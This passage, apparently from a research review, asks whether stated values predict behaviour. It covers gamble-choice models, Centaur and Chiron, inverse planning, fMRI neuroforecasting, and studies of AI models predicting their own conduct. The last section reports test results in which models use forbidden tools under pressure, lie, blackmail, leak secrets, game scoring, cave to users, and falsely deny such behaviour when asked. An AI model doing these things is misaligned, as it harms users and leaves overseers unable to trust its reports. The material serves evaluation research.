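The distinction between stated values and fitted utilities also applies to research on how people choose between gambles, where the models are more precise. Suppose someone can have €40 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of €100. The gamble is worth €50 on average, but many people prefer the €40. Expected utility theory explains this by giving each amount a utility and multiplying that utility by the probability of getting the amount. If the utility of money is its square root, the €40 has a utility of about 6.3, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10, or 5. The shape of the utility curve describes how cautious the person is about money.

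Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory adds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that losses count for more. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, treating a 1 per cent chance as about 5.5 per cent. With their typical figures, a 1 per cent chance of winning €100 is worth about €3.70 to someone, although its average payout is €1. This helps explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

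These numbers resemble values because they describe what matters to a person and how much, but researchers calculate them from the person's choices instead of asking. Someone whose choices imply strong loss aversion might not rate security highly on Schwartz's questionnaire.

In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested how useful the structure of these theories is. They collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment, and trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. One network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any curve for the utility of money. Another had to follow prospect theory and could also learn how people treat probabilities. A less constrained network scored each gamble without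 following either theory, and the least constrained could let the appeal of one gamble depend on the other.

When trained on only a small part of the data, the networks that followed a theory were better at predicting choices between new gambles. They were built, for instance, to multiply utilities by some function of the probabilities, so they did not have to learn this from examples. With all the data, the least constrained network was the most accurate, so these assumptions were now limiting the other networks. Peterson and colleagues then built a model that switched between two utility curves and two ways of treating probabilities, depending on the gambles. It was nearly as accurate as the least constrained network and much easier to understand.

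The advantage of utilities here is largest when data are scarce, like the advantage of a goal-based description over a device description in the work of Orseau and colleagues. But Peterson and colleagues predicted the choices of groups, so their results don't show whether describing one person's preferences would help predict what she does.

The winning models may also have learned patterns specific to how people answered on the website where they took part. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared this data with choices from a laboratory. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split, as if they were answering more carelessly. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added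 this kind of randomness. A model's success on new gambles from the same website is therefore weaker evidence that it can predict people's choices elsewhere.

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used one model for many kinds of choice instead of a separate formula for each. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and each transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. Centaur reads a transcript up to a certain point and predicts the next choice.

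Binz and colleagues kept about a tenth of the participants out of the training data. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, the average logarithmic scores for these new people, where lower is better, were 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 57 and 56 per cent for the choice a person made. Centaur also beat the alternatives when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option to a task with two, or used logic problems unlike anything in its extra training.

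Centaur therefore improves on the specialised models in an out-of-sample test. But its main evidence about a new participant is the transcript of what she has already done in the experiment, such as picking the left-hand slot machine nine times. Its success is mostly evidence for combining past behaviour with a description of the situation, and it doesn't show that asking her about her values would have helped.

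Binz and colleagues also proposed Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and critics have objected mainly to this claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts many choices well but questions what this reveals about human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is a wider critique of treating prediction as explanation. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where people have obvious limits. Most people can repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could repeat hundreds.

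A more important problem for forecasting is that Centaur may rely partly on regular patterns in how people answer these experiments. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices in some of them better than the specialised models did. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose a particular option, which a person would obey, Centaur did not reliably follow it. Relying on those patterns would be enough to predict another participant in the same experiment, but it could fail when new instructions change what people do. *BehaviorBench* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how well models like Centaur work across tasks, settings and populations.

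### A model that starts from self-reports

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, come closer to testing stated values. Their model, Chiron, dated November 2026, predicts a person's answers from other things she has said about herself, such as questionnaire answers, essays and posts on social media. (Other researchers build a simulation of a person from a long interview with her.)

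Chiron, an adapted version of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, converts a person's records into a list of numbers that represents the person. One part of the model compares this list with patterns for 109 psychological characteristics, including Schwartz's ten values, and gives a score for each. The other part uses the same list to answer multiple-choice questions about the person. Ye and colleagues trained both parts together, expecting that learning to measure the characteristics would improve the predictions.

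They tested it on 4,767 cases in 29 areas against four other language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same records. Chiron answered 50.4 per cent of the questions correctly, averaged across areas, and the others between 38.2 and 41.8 per cent. The other models had to answer without their usual step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Chiron's lead also varied a great deal:

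| What the models predicted | Chiron | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Statements withheld from people's blogs | 88.7% | 68.2% |
| Whether Reddit posts carried a label of low self-esteem | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| Answers to the World Values Survey | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Interest in different kinds of work | 46.4% | 45.6% |
| Answers to the SAPA personality questionnaire | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Chiron had trained on other examples from the first three areas. For the blogs and the survey, these came from different people, but for the Reddit posts, Ye and colleagues report only that the posts were different. For the blogs, another language model had turned the withheld statements into questions with four possible answers. Chiron had trained on thousands of records made the same way, so it may have learned how such questions are usually built as well as something about the bloggers. Of the 29 areas, only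 the SAPA questionnaire appeared nowhere in its training, and its lead there was far too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of these predictions concern answers to questionnaires, though Ye and colleagues call them all predictions of behaviour. In one of their examples, Chiron uses a person's views on family and work to predict whether she will say that cheating on taxes can be justified, not whether she cheats. In Corey's study of students who marked their own tests, the students' attitudes to cheating were almost unrelated to how much they cheated, so a model could predict their attitudes very well but hardly predict their cheating at all.

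The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that always chooses the most common answer. All the models saw the person's records, so without this baseline we can't tell how much a person's other answers improved the predictions. The baseline might do quite well on the World Values Survey, where even the weakest model scored 62.6 per cent.

Ye and colleagues gave Chiron records of invented people and gradually changed the records to show that measuring characteristics supports prediction. In one case, they replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones. Chiron's score for the person's conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89, and its prediction of how much the person would like maintaining employee records rose from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. Across all 109 characteristics, the scores and the predicted answers nearly always rose together.

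This makes the predictions easier to interpret, but it does not show that they are more accurate, since the people were invented and had no real answers to compare the predictions with. The outputs of the two parts could also change together simply because both parts use the same records. A direct test would be to train a second version of Chiron without the 109 characteristics and compare the two versions' errors on real people. Chiron's measurements are also only modestly accurate. When it scored people from their writing, its scores correlated with their questionnaire results at 0.39 on average, against 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. That test covered nine characteristics, such as anxiety and extraversion, and none was a value.

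### Predicting actions from inferred goals

Another group of models infers goals from actions, without using statements. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum start from how a sensible agent would act if it had a certain goal, then work backwards from an agent's observed actions to its goal. They call this inverse planning and present it as a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance.

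Suppose a figure in a maze could be heading for A, B or C, and each is equally likely. It takes a step north. A sensible agent would do this 80 per cent of the time if it wanted A, 40 per cent if it wanted B and 10 per cent if it wanted C. Dividing each figure by their total gives a 62 per cent chance that the goal is A, 31 per cent for B and 8 per cent for C. The observer can now predict whether the figure will go through a gap in the next wall. If an agent would do that 90 per cent of the time for A, 20 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C, the forecast is 62 per cent. Before the step north it was 40 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

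In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of this kind and asked them to judge the figure's goal. They compared the answers with several planning models and with a simpler rule that used only the direction of the latest movement. When people judged the goal as the figure moved, the simple rule matched their answers almost as well as the best planning model, with both correlations above 0.9. The rule did worse when people judged in hindsight what the goal had been at an earlier moment, because they then used the whole path. In a third experiment, people saw how the figure had moved before and predicted what it would do next. A model that allowed for intermediate goals on the way to a final one helped explain their predictions.

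The same researchers made the task harder in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. A building hides a second parking space, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building. A model that inferred both his desires and his beliefs had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings of his desires. The correlation fell to 0.67 for a model that assumed he already knew where every truck was, and to 0.61 for one that ignored what he learned by looking.

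These correlations measure how closely the models match observers' judgements. The student is a moving dot with no lunch preferences, so even if the observers all agreed, there would be no way to check whether they were right. The experiments are good evidence that people can reason from actions to goals in simple settings, though Morton and Andrews doubt that people usually predict each other this way. The experiments are not evidence that the resulting predictions are accurate, and they involve immediate goals like lunch, not broad values.

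Still, the example shows how an inferred desire could improve on a record of past choices. The student ate Korean food, so a simple behavioural baseline would predict that he will eat it again tomorrow. If the Mexican truck is there tomorrow, someone using the inferred desire would predict that he will eat there instead. Researchers could test this prediction with real students and real trucks, and could also ask some of the students beforehand which food they like best. The answer might add little for an observer who had watched the whole walk, but it could be very useful to someone who had seen only the receipt.

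## Brain measurements compared with what people say

Dennett's Martian could forecast what people do from physics alone. Human researchers have much cruder physical measurements, mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Several studies have compared these measurements with what the same people say. These comparisons are the closest that research on humans comes to testing a physical model against stated values.

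### From blood flow to a forecast

An fMRI scanner detects brain cells firing only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When cells in one area work harder, the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood within a few seconds, and the scanner picks up the change because oxygen alters the blood's magnetic properties. It records this signal for thousands of small cubes of brain, typically every second or two.

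To make a forecast, researchers often average the measurements from the cubes in one region and subtract the region's average during a comparison task, such as reading plain facts. They can add the resulting number for each person to a forecast based on stated intentions, as the charity added its questionnaire to past gifts. Some of the thousands of cubes will match any behaviour by chance, so researchers should choose the region in advance.

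### Health messages

Emily Falk, Berkman, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Persuasion-Induced Behavior Change From the Brain*, scanned people while they received persuasive messages about sunscreen. There were 20 participants, according to Medical Xpress (2010), and the researchers had looked for people who did not use sunscreen every day. A week later, the participants reported how often they had used it. The researchers had chosen in advance a part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and its response to the messages correlated at 0.49 with the change in sunscreen use. In cross-validation, this response explained an average of 23 per cent of the variance in that change beyond what attitudes and intentions explained.

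Falk told Medical Xpress that the brain seems to reveal something important that people may not realise about themselves. However, with 20 people, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.77. The participants also reported their own sunscreen use, so errors in self-reports affect the measured outcome as well as the predictors.

A second study avoided that problem by measuring carbon monoxide in smokers' breath, which shows how much they have smoked recently. In *Neural Activity During Health Messaging Predicts Reductions in Smoking*, Falk, Berkman, Whalen and Lieberman (2011) showed professionally made advertisements to 28 smokers who were trying to quit and scanned their brains at the same time. They tested the smokers' breath before the scan and a month after. The smokers' intentions, their confidence that they could quit and how well they could relate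 to the advertisements together explained 15 per cent of the variance in the change in carbon monoxide. Adding the brain response raised this to 35 per cent. The researchers used the brain region that had predicted behaviour best in the sunscreen study, which tested it on new people and a new behaviour.

The statements in this study were weak predictors. With 28 people, three columns of random numbers would on average explain about 11 per cent of the variance. If each kind of statement counted as one predictor, a standard correction reduces the 15 per cent explained by the statements alone to about 4, and the 35 per cent explained by the statements and the brain response together to about 24. The brain response still seems to improve the forecast, but the statements alone predicted very little.

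In *Modulating the neural bases of persuasion*, Vezich, Katzman and colleagues (2017) again studied sunscreen use, this time in 37 women, 18 of whom had not been using it. Each woman saw ten advertisements about the benefits of sunscreen, ten about the harm of going without it, ten about how to apply it and ten that only listed facts. Before the session, the women intended to use sunscreen on an average of 2.2 of the next seven days. Afterwards, they intended to use it on 5.0 days, but they later reported using it on only 3.2.

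The same brain region's response to the advertisements about benefits correlated at 0.34 with later sunscreen use, after allowing for intentions. For the advertisements about harm, the correlation was 0.045. The correlation for the advertisements about benefits came entirely from the women who had not been using sunscreen, for whom it was 0.46. For existing users it was −0.07.

None of the new users had used sunscreen in the week before, so their brain responses can't simply have reflected differences in recent behaviour. But with 18 women, the plausible range for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.77. The correlation was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a link in the direction they had predicted, and it would have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided test.

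The analysis of the whole group left out past behaviour. Judging by the published averages, whether a woman already used sunscreen explains about 38 per cent of the variance in her later use. The brain response to the advertisements about benefits explained about 12 per cent of the variance that remained after intentions. These are percentages of different totals, but a forecaster would clearly do well to ask about sunscreen use in the past week before paying for a brain scan.

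### Forecasting a crowd from thirty brains

Other researchers scan a few people to forecast what thousands of others will do. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, showed 30 people appeals for 36 documentary films from Kickstarter, a website where the public funds projects. In the scanner, participants had $5 each and decided whether to fund each film. One decision, chosen at random, was carried out. After the scan, they rated how much they liked each film, how likely it was to reach its funding target and how it had made them feel.

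The researchers then forecast each participant's own choices and whether each film reached its target on the website weeks later. For the website forecasts, they averaged every measure across the participants and also used the participants' choices as a predictor. They later repeated the study with 32 new people and another 36 films. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were right.

| Forecast made from | Participants' own choices | Website, first study | Website, second study |
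|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (for the website, choices too) | 86.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| Whole brain | 58.7% | 67% | – |

The ratings predicted participants' own choices far better than the brain measurements did, and combining the two was no better than using the ratings alone. This comparison favors the ratings because people gave them after choosing, and they may have rated a film highly because they had just agreed to fund it. A charity trying to predict people's choices would have to collect the ratings beforehand.

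For the website, though, brain activity predicted funding somewhat better than participants' ratings and choices, which were little better than chance. The predictive activity was in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds when people anticipate something good. The medial prefrontal cortex helped predict what participants chose but not what the public funded. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people have similar first emotional reactions to an appeal but then weigh it up in more personal ways. Maria might warm to a film about refugees as much as anyone, then decline to fund it because she has already spent her budget for the month.

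It is less certain that brain measurements beat simpler forecasts. In the second study, 22 of the 36 films failed to reach their target, so someone who always forecast failure would also have been right 61 per cent of the time, unless the researchers balanced the two outcomes for this test as they did for individual choices. In the first study, half the films succeeded, so the whole-brain result of 67 per cent beats a constant guess. But the picture on the appeal also helped predict the outcome. Films whose picture showed a face succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for films whose picture showed a place. Forecasting success for faces and failure for places would have been right for 20 of the 24 films with such pictures. This rule is free to apply, but if it was found in these 36 films, it would still need to be tested on others.

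Later work gives some support to the view that brain responses generalize from one group of people to another. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used data from two experiments to forecast choices in internet markets. The accuracy of forecasts based on behaviour depended on how closely the participants resembled the people in the market, while forecasts based on brain activity were better than chance regardless. A company that can recruit a representative sample therefore has less reason to scan participants' brains.

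*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, published in January 2026, used scalp electrodes to record viewers' brain activity while they watched entrepreneurs pitch for money. The balance of activity between the left and right sides of the front of the head, averaged over viewers, had a correlation of 0.66 with the amounts the entrepreneurs raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions of who would get a deal. The published significance levels imply that there were only about 14 pitches, so the plausible ranges for the two correlations, roughly 0.20 to 0.88 and −0.09 to 0.80, mostly overlap.

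All of these results are about market totals. A charity could use them to choose between two appeals, but not to predict whether a particular person will respond to either one.

### Seconds before a button press

The best-known attempt to predict single decisions from the brain is an experiment that Chun Siong Soon and colleagues published in 2008. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes, participants pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they liked, then reported when they had become aware of deciding. The researchers trained a computer program on patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses, and tested whether it could predict other presses. According to *Free will debates*, two regions carried information about the choice seven to ten seconds before the moment when people said they had decided.

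The predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the program is equally reliable for every press, it provides about 0.03 of the one bit needed to specify left or right. A person's last few presses may also predict the next one better than chance, without a scanner, because people who try to choose freely tend to switch sides more often than they would if they chose at random.

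In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues, including Soon, repeated the task in a more powerful scanner. They regard the front of the brain as a candidate for where such decisions begin unconsciously. *Free will debates* objects that researchers can interpret the early activity in more than one way. For example, it may reflect a slight leaning towards one side that the person could still reverse.

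This task is very different from forecasting whether Maria will give to charity this year. Participants have no reason to prefer either button, so their values are irrelevant, and they can't say beforehand which one they will press because they haven't decided. The signal also lasts only seconds. Between a scan in January and a donation in December, Maria will get letters, talk to friends and perhaps change jobs, and none of this is in her brain in January. A forecast for the year needs something about her that lasts, such as a habit, a value or a stable feature of her brain.

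### Small samples and noisy scans

Stable features of the brain are only weakly related to how people differ. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three collections of scans, covering about 50,000 people, to correlate brain structure and activity with measures such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. In the main analysis, the typical correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new people was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance.

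The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that in samples that small, an estimated correlation could differ from the true one by as much as 0.52 in either direction. Studies that happen to overestimate the correlation are the ones that pass a significance test, so published correlations tend to be too large. When samples had fewer than 500 people, a significant result appeared again in a second sample of the same size only about 5 per cent of the time. Even with nearly 2,000 people in each sample, the figure was 25 per cent. Most studies stay small because scanning costs about $1,000 an hour.

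The measurements are also noisy. Researchers can scan people twice on the same task and calculate an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if the differences between people stay the same and close to 0 if they don't. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites a review by Elliott and others that found an average of 0.397 across 90 studies, just below the usual cutoff for "fair" reliability. Regions chosen in advance did better in *The YOUth cohort study*, averaging between 0.44 and 0.64, depending on the task and the comparison. People's behaviour in one of the tasks was much more repeatable, at 0.85.

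*Model Specification and the Reliability of fMRI Results* explains that low reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. At a reliability of 0.397, the measured brain response would correlate with behaviour at only about 0.63, even if the true response determined behaviour completely. The sunscreen study's correlation of 0.49 therefore looks suspiciously high. If the region was about as reliable as the average, the underlying correlation would have to be nearly 0.8, and higher still after allowing for mistakes in what people remembered about their sunscreen use. The true correlation is probably smaller, with the 0.49 inflated by chance in a sample of 20 participants.

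Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) reply in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many brain regions can give repeatable results without thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that a study's design matters as well as its size. Marek and colleagues themselves exempt experiments that intervene or that compare the same person under different conditions, because the effects are usually larger.

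The last reply applies better to the crowdfunding study than to the health studies. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson compared each participant's responses to different films. The sunscreen and smoking studies showed everyone persuasive messages but then compared brain responses between people, and small samples are most misleading in that kind of comparison. Those studies did have the advantage of testing a single brain region chosen in advance. Low test-retest reliability may also partly reflect real change, since people may respond differently to an advertisement the second time they see it.

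Doubts remain after recent attempts at replication. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, from April 2026, reports difficulty replicating an earlier link between personality and brain networks. It does not rule out a link, and suggests testing one or a few strong summary measures instead of the whole brain. For the health messages, the equivalent would be a much larger study of the one region. By Westfall and Yarkoni's figures, 200 people would be enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.2.

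### A rival to values, or another way to measure them?

Activity in the region behind the forehead may predict who will use sunscreen, and the researchers who study it mostly explain this in terms of what people value. Vezich and colleagues propose that the region is active when someone sees value in a message and fits it into her idea of herself, which they call self-value integration. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* found that later changes in behaviour were related to activity in this region and to its links with the ventral striatum, another region that researchers associate with value. The title of *Brain activity in self and value related regions* (2015), a study of online antismoking messages, also describes the predictors in terms of self and value.

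If this interpretation is right, the scan is more a second way of measuring something close to Maria's values than a competitor to them. Like an inferred value, it doesn't depend on what she says. But the interpretation is uncertain. The region is active in many kinds of thought, so its activity alone doesn't show that someone finds value in an advertisement. Also, "value" here means how much one message matters to a person at that moment, which is closer to an attitude than to a broad goal such as security.

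The scan may also improve predictions beyond people's statements only because the questionnaires measured intentions crudely. In Westfall and Yarkoni's example, ice cream sales seemed informative for a similar reason, because the temperature ratings were poor. If so, better questions might achieve much of the same gain as the scan.

The evidence so far supports using brain measurements alongside people's statements in some forecasts, but not instead of them. None of these studies asked participants about broad values, so they can't show whether a scan would make those answers unnecessary. To find out, researchers could give several hundred people Schwartz's questionnaire before scanning them, record what they had done over the previous year, and test which of the answers, scans and past behavior improved forecasts of what they did the following year.

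## Tests on AI language models

Testing questionnaires, brain scans and past records together on several hundred people would be slow and expensive. Researchers can run similar comparisons on AI language models much more cheaply. They can ask a model thousands of questions about itself, put it in thousands of test situations, and repeat any of them under nearly identical conditions. They can also start each test in a new conversation so the model can't see its earlier answers, whereas a person might remember a questionnaire from months before.

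But a model's statements don't come from the same source as a person's. Maria's answer about helping draws on decades of her own giving. A language model learns mostly from text, including text about AI assistants, and its developer then trains it to answer in certain ways. It could therefore describe quite well how assistants behave without having information about itself.

### Conflicting results

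Blandfort and Pawar list four studies that report lasting gaps between what models say and what they do, including *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025), by Ruoxi Xu and colleagues. Another, by Pranav Mahajan and colleagues (2026), examines how the size of the gap depends on the way researchers question the models.

Questionnaires designed for people have also been poor predictors of what models do. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models gave coherent answers to personality questionnaires, but the answers failed to predict their choices in behavioural tasks, according to a later paper by several of the same researchers, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Jana Jung and colleagues (2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality had a weak or even negative relationship with what models did in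 more realistic use.

Other studies have found that stated preferences or values do predict behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar count three papers among these. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) used dilemmas to find out which values models put first. Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, studied when models' preferences predict what they do later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a horse.

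Both groups of results can be right, because they concern different statements, behaviours and settings. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither group includes a comparison between models' statements and a forecast made without consulting the model. For example, a model that correctly says it would refuse to help with a crime may only be describing what most AI assistants do. A correct statement is still useful to someone who only wants to know what the model will do, but it is much less useful to someone choosing between two models that would make the same statement.

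### Asking a model how it will behave

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six companies between June and August 2026. They ran three of the more powerful ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives 12 entries in all. The tests covered nine kinds of behaviour:

- giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees
- answering exam questions correctly
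- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- favouring some groups of people in decisions such as loans and parole
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer who keeps insisting
- passing that customer to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in an invented workplace

In the first of these, a model answers exam questions in many subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists on a different answer. The researchers record how often the model gives in for each subject. They also ask the model to predict these rates, and correlate its predictions with the results across 23 subjects.

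These correlations therefore differ from those in surveys of people, which might show that people who value helping give more than people who don't. Each correlation here compares situations for a single model, which is more like asking Maria in which months she will give most. A model that gives the same answer for every situation scores zero, because that answer can't help rank the situations. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted for every subject that it would never give in.

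Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of making the predictions. They chose the exact wording and settings on one part of the data and calculated the final correlations once, on another part. The table shows ten of the results, averaged over models and behaviours. (A few methods didn't apply to every behaviour.)

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Given only a description of the situation** | |
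| Model's answer about itself | 0.04 |
| Which of two conflicting values it would put first | 0.09 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Which of two situations would more often lead it to act | 0.22 |
| **Given the model's record in other situations** | |
| Model's answer about itself | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it | 0.28 |
| **Given the exact test items** | |
| Model's answer about itself | 0.24 |
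| Model's answer about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| **Without asking any model** | |
| Other models' average behaviour in the same situation | 0.53 |

The question about conflicting values comes closest to testing stated values. Blandfort and Pawar named two values at stake in a situation and asked in how many of 100 such situations the model would put one above the other. The correlation averaged 0.09, ranging from −0.09 for discrimination to 0.26 for lying under pressure. They did not test a broad questionnaire like Schwartz's, but it would probably do no better, because specificity matching implies that questions about the situation itself predict behaviour better.

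Careless answers do not seem to explain the weak results, because models gave much the same predictions when asked again. The researchers also tried a survey technique in which a respondent reports only how many actions on a list it would take, without admitting to any particular one, but the average correlation in a trial with six models was zero. Some models denied more when told exactly what the test measured. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would choose the wrong answer to earn points 75 per cent of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the question named the behaviour.

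### Is the answer about this model?

A model that sees the exact test items can partly work out how an assistant would respond to them. To test how much of the model's answer was specific to itself, Blandfort and Pawar showed it the same items but asked about capable AI agents in general. The correlation was 0.28 for agents in general and 0.24 for the model itself. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but asking about the model itself is unlikely to be much better.

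The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. This comparison slightly favours the other models, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. A further check avoids that advantage by comparing each model's answers with the behaviour of every model separately. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

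Reading its own record also gave a model no special advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that was not among those tested, made better predictions from the same record. Sonnet 4 might simply be better at using such records, so the researchers also had six of the tested models read each other's records. A model predicted its own behaviour from its own record no better than it predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record.

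The 0.53 for other models' average behaviour is the highest figure in the table, but Blandfort and Pawar warn against treating it as a bar that self-prediction has to clear. They use it to separate what models have in common from what is individual. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling expressed as a correlation, then the individual share of the predictable variance is

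1 − (r / c)²

With invented values of 0.6 for r and 0.9 for c, the share is 56 per cent. In the actual tests it was about 4 per cent for exam questions, because models do badly on the same subjects, and as high as 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules. Even a model with accurate self-knowledge could score low on the exam test, because almost nothing in its results is particular to that model. The low scores on the airline test are harder to explain. Other models' behaviour was no help in predicting a model's rule-breaking, but the correlation for the model's answers about itself was still only 0.01 when it was given a description and 0.11 when it was given the test items. However, the airline correlations are based on just seven situations, and the model saw only the start of what became a long conversation.

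Blandfort and Pawar used a partial correlation to measure how much a model's own answer adds to a forecast based on the other models' results. The correlation was 0.04 for direct self-report, where the true value could easily be zero, and 0.12 for predictions from the exact items, which accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the remaining variance. Even this small gain may not reflect self-knowledge, since a model could notice something about the items that the other models' average behaviour misses.

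The researchers kept only cases where repeated measurements should correlate with the first set at 0.5 or more. A record of the model's behaviour in the same situation would therefore predict its behaviour better than any of the questions. Asking the model may be useful only where nobody can test its behaviour directly, which was the problem Blandfort and Pawar set out to address.

### Denials and flattering answers

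Asking models about themselves made their predictions more flattering. Across six harmful behaviours, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

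One recommendation is to ask about AI agents in general rather than about the model itself, because the answers understate harmful behaviour less. However, the typical error was no smaller, as predictions from a description missed the true rate by an average of 27 percentage points when the question was about agents in general and 25 when it was about the model. Less bias on average also doesn't guarantee a better forecast of a particular behaviour. For choosing wrong answers to earn points, predictions from the general question were 31 percentage points too high, while those from the question about the model were only 2 too low.

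Models may interpret the two questions differently. A model often answers exactly 0 when asked what it would do, as if stating a policy, but more often estimates a frequency when asked what a typical assistant would do. A person might similarly answer "I don't lie" when asked about herself and "most people lie now and then" when asked about others. If models do interpret the questions this way, part of the problem is that asking a model about itself prompts a commitment when the forecaster needs a probability.

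In the forbidden-tool test, a model's denial was of little use for predicting its behaviour. Given a description of the situation, every model predicted that it would never use the tool. GPT-5.5 never did in the ten test situations, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 when it used reasoning, but the others used it about 42 per cent of the time on average. Nobody could have distinguished the true denials from the false ones by reading them. The correlations leave out the true denials because situations cannot be ranked by a rate that is always zero. They therefore measure how well a model predicts when it will misbehave, and don't count a correct prediction that it never will.

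The self-reports of more powerful models did not clearly predict behaviour better than those of smaller models. On the four tests suitable for comparison, their correlation with behaviour was only 0.02 higher. The plausible range for this difference was −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

### Training models to predict themselves

A model might learn about itself from a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on how often it had answered yes to various kinds of question, then tested it on kinds left out of the training. Each model had to predict how much more often it would endorse something when that meant answering yes rather than no. All four models improved. The correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

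But the training also slightly changed how the models behaved, so researchers have to measure their behaviour again afterwards. Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the discrimination test, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models rose by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect better self-knowledge. The models' self-reports did not consistently improve on the tests of exam questions or giving in to users.

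In another experiment, which followed work by Felix Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the average correlation between how it said it tends to behave and how it behaved barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Similarly, Maria might know what she would say to a collector at the door today without knowing how often she gives in a year.

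### When the questionnaire stays in the conversation

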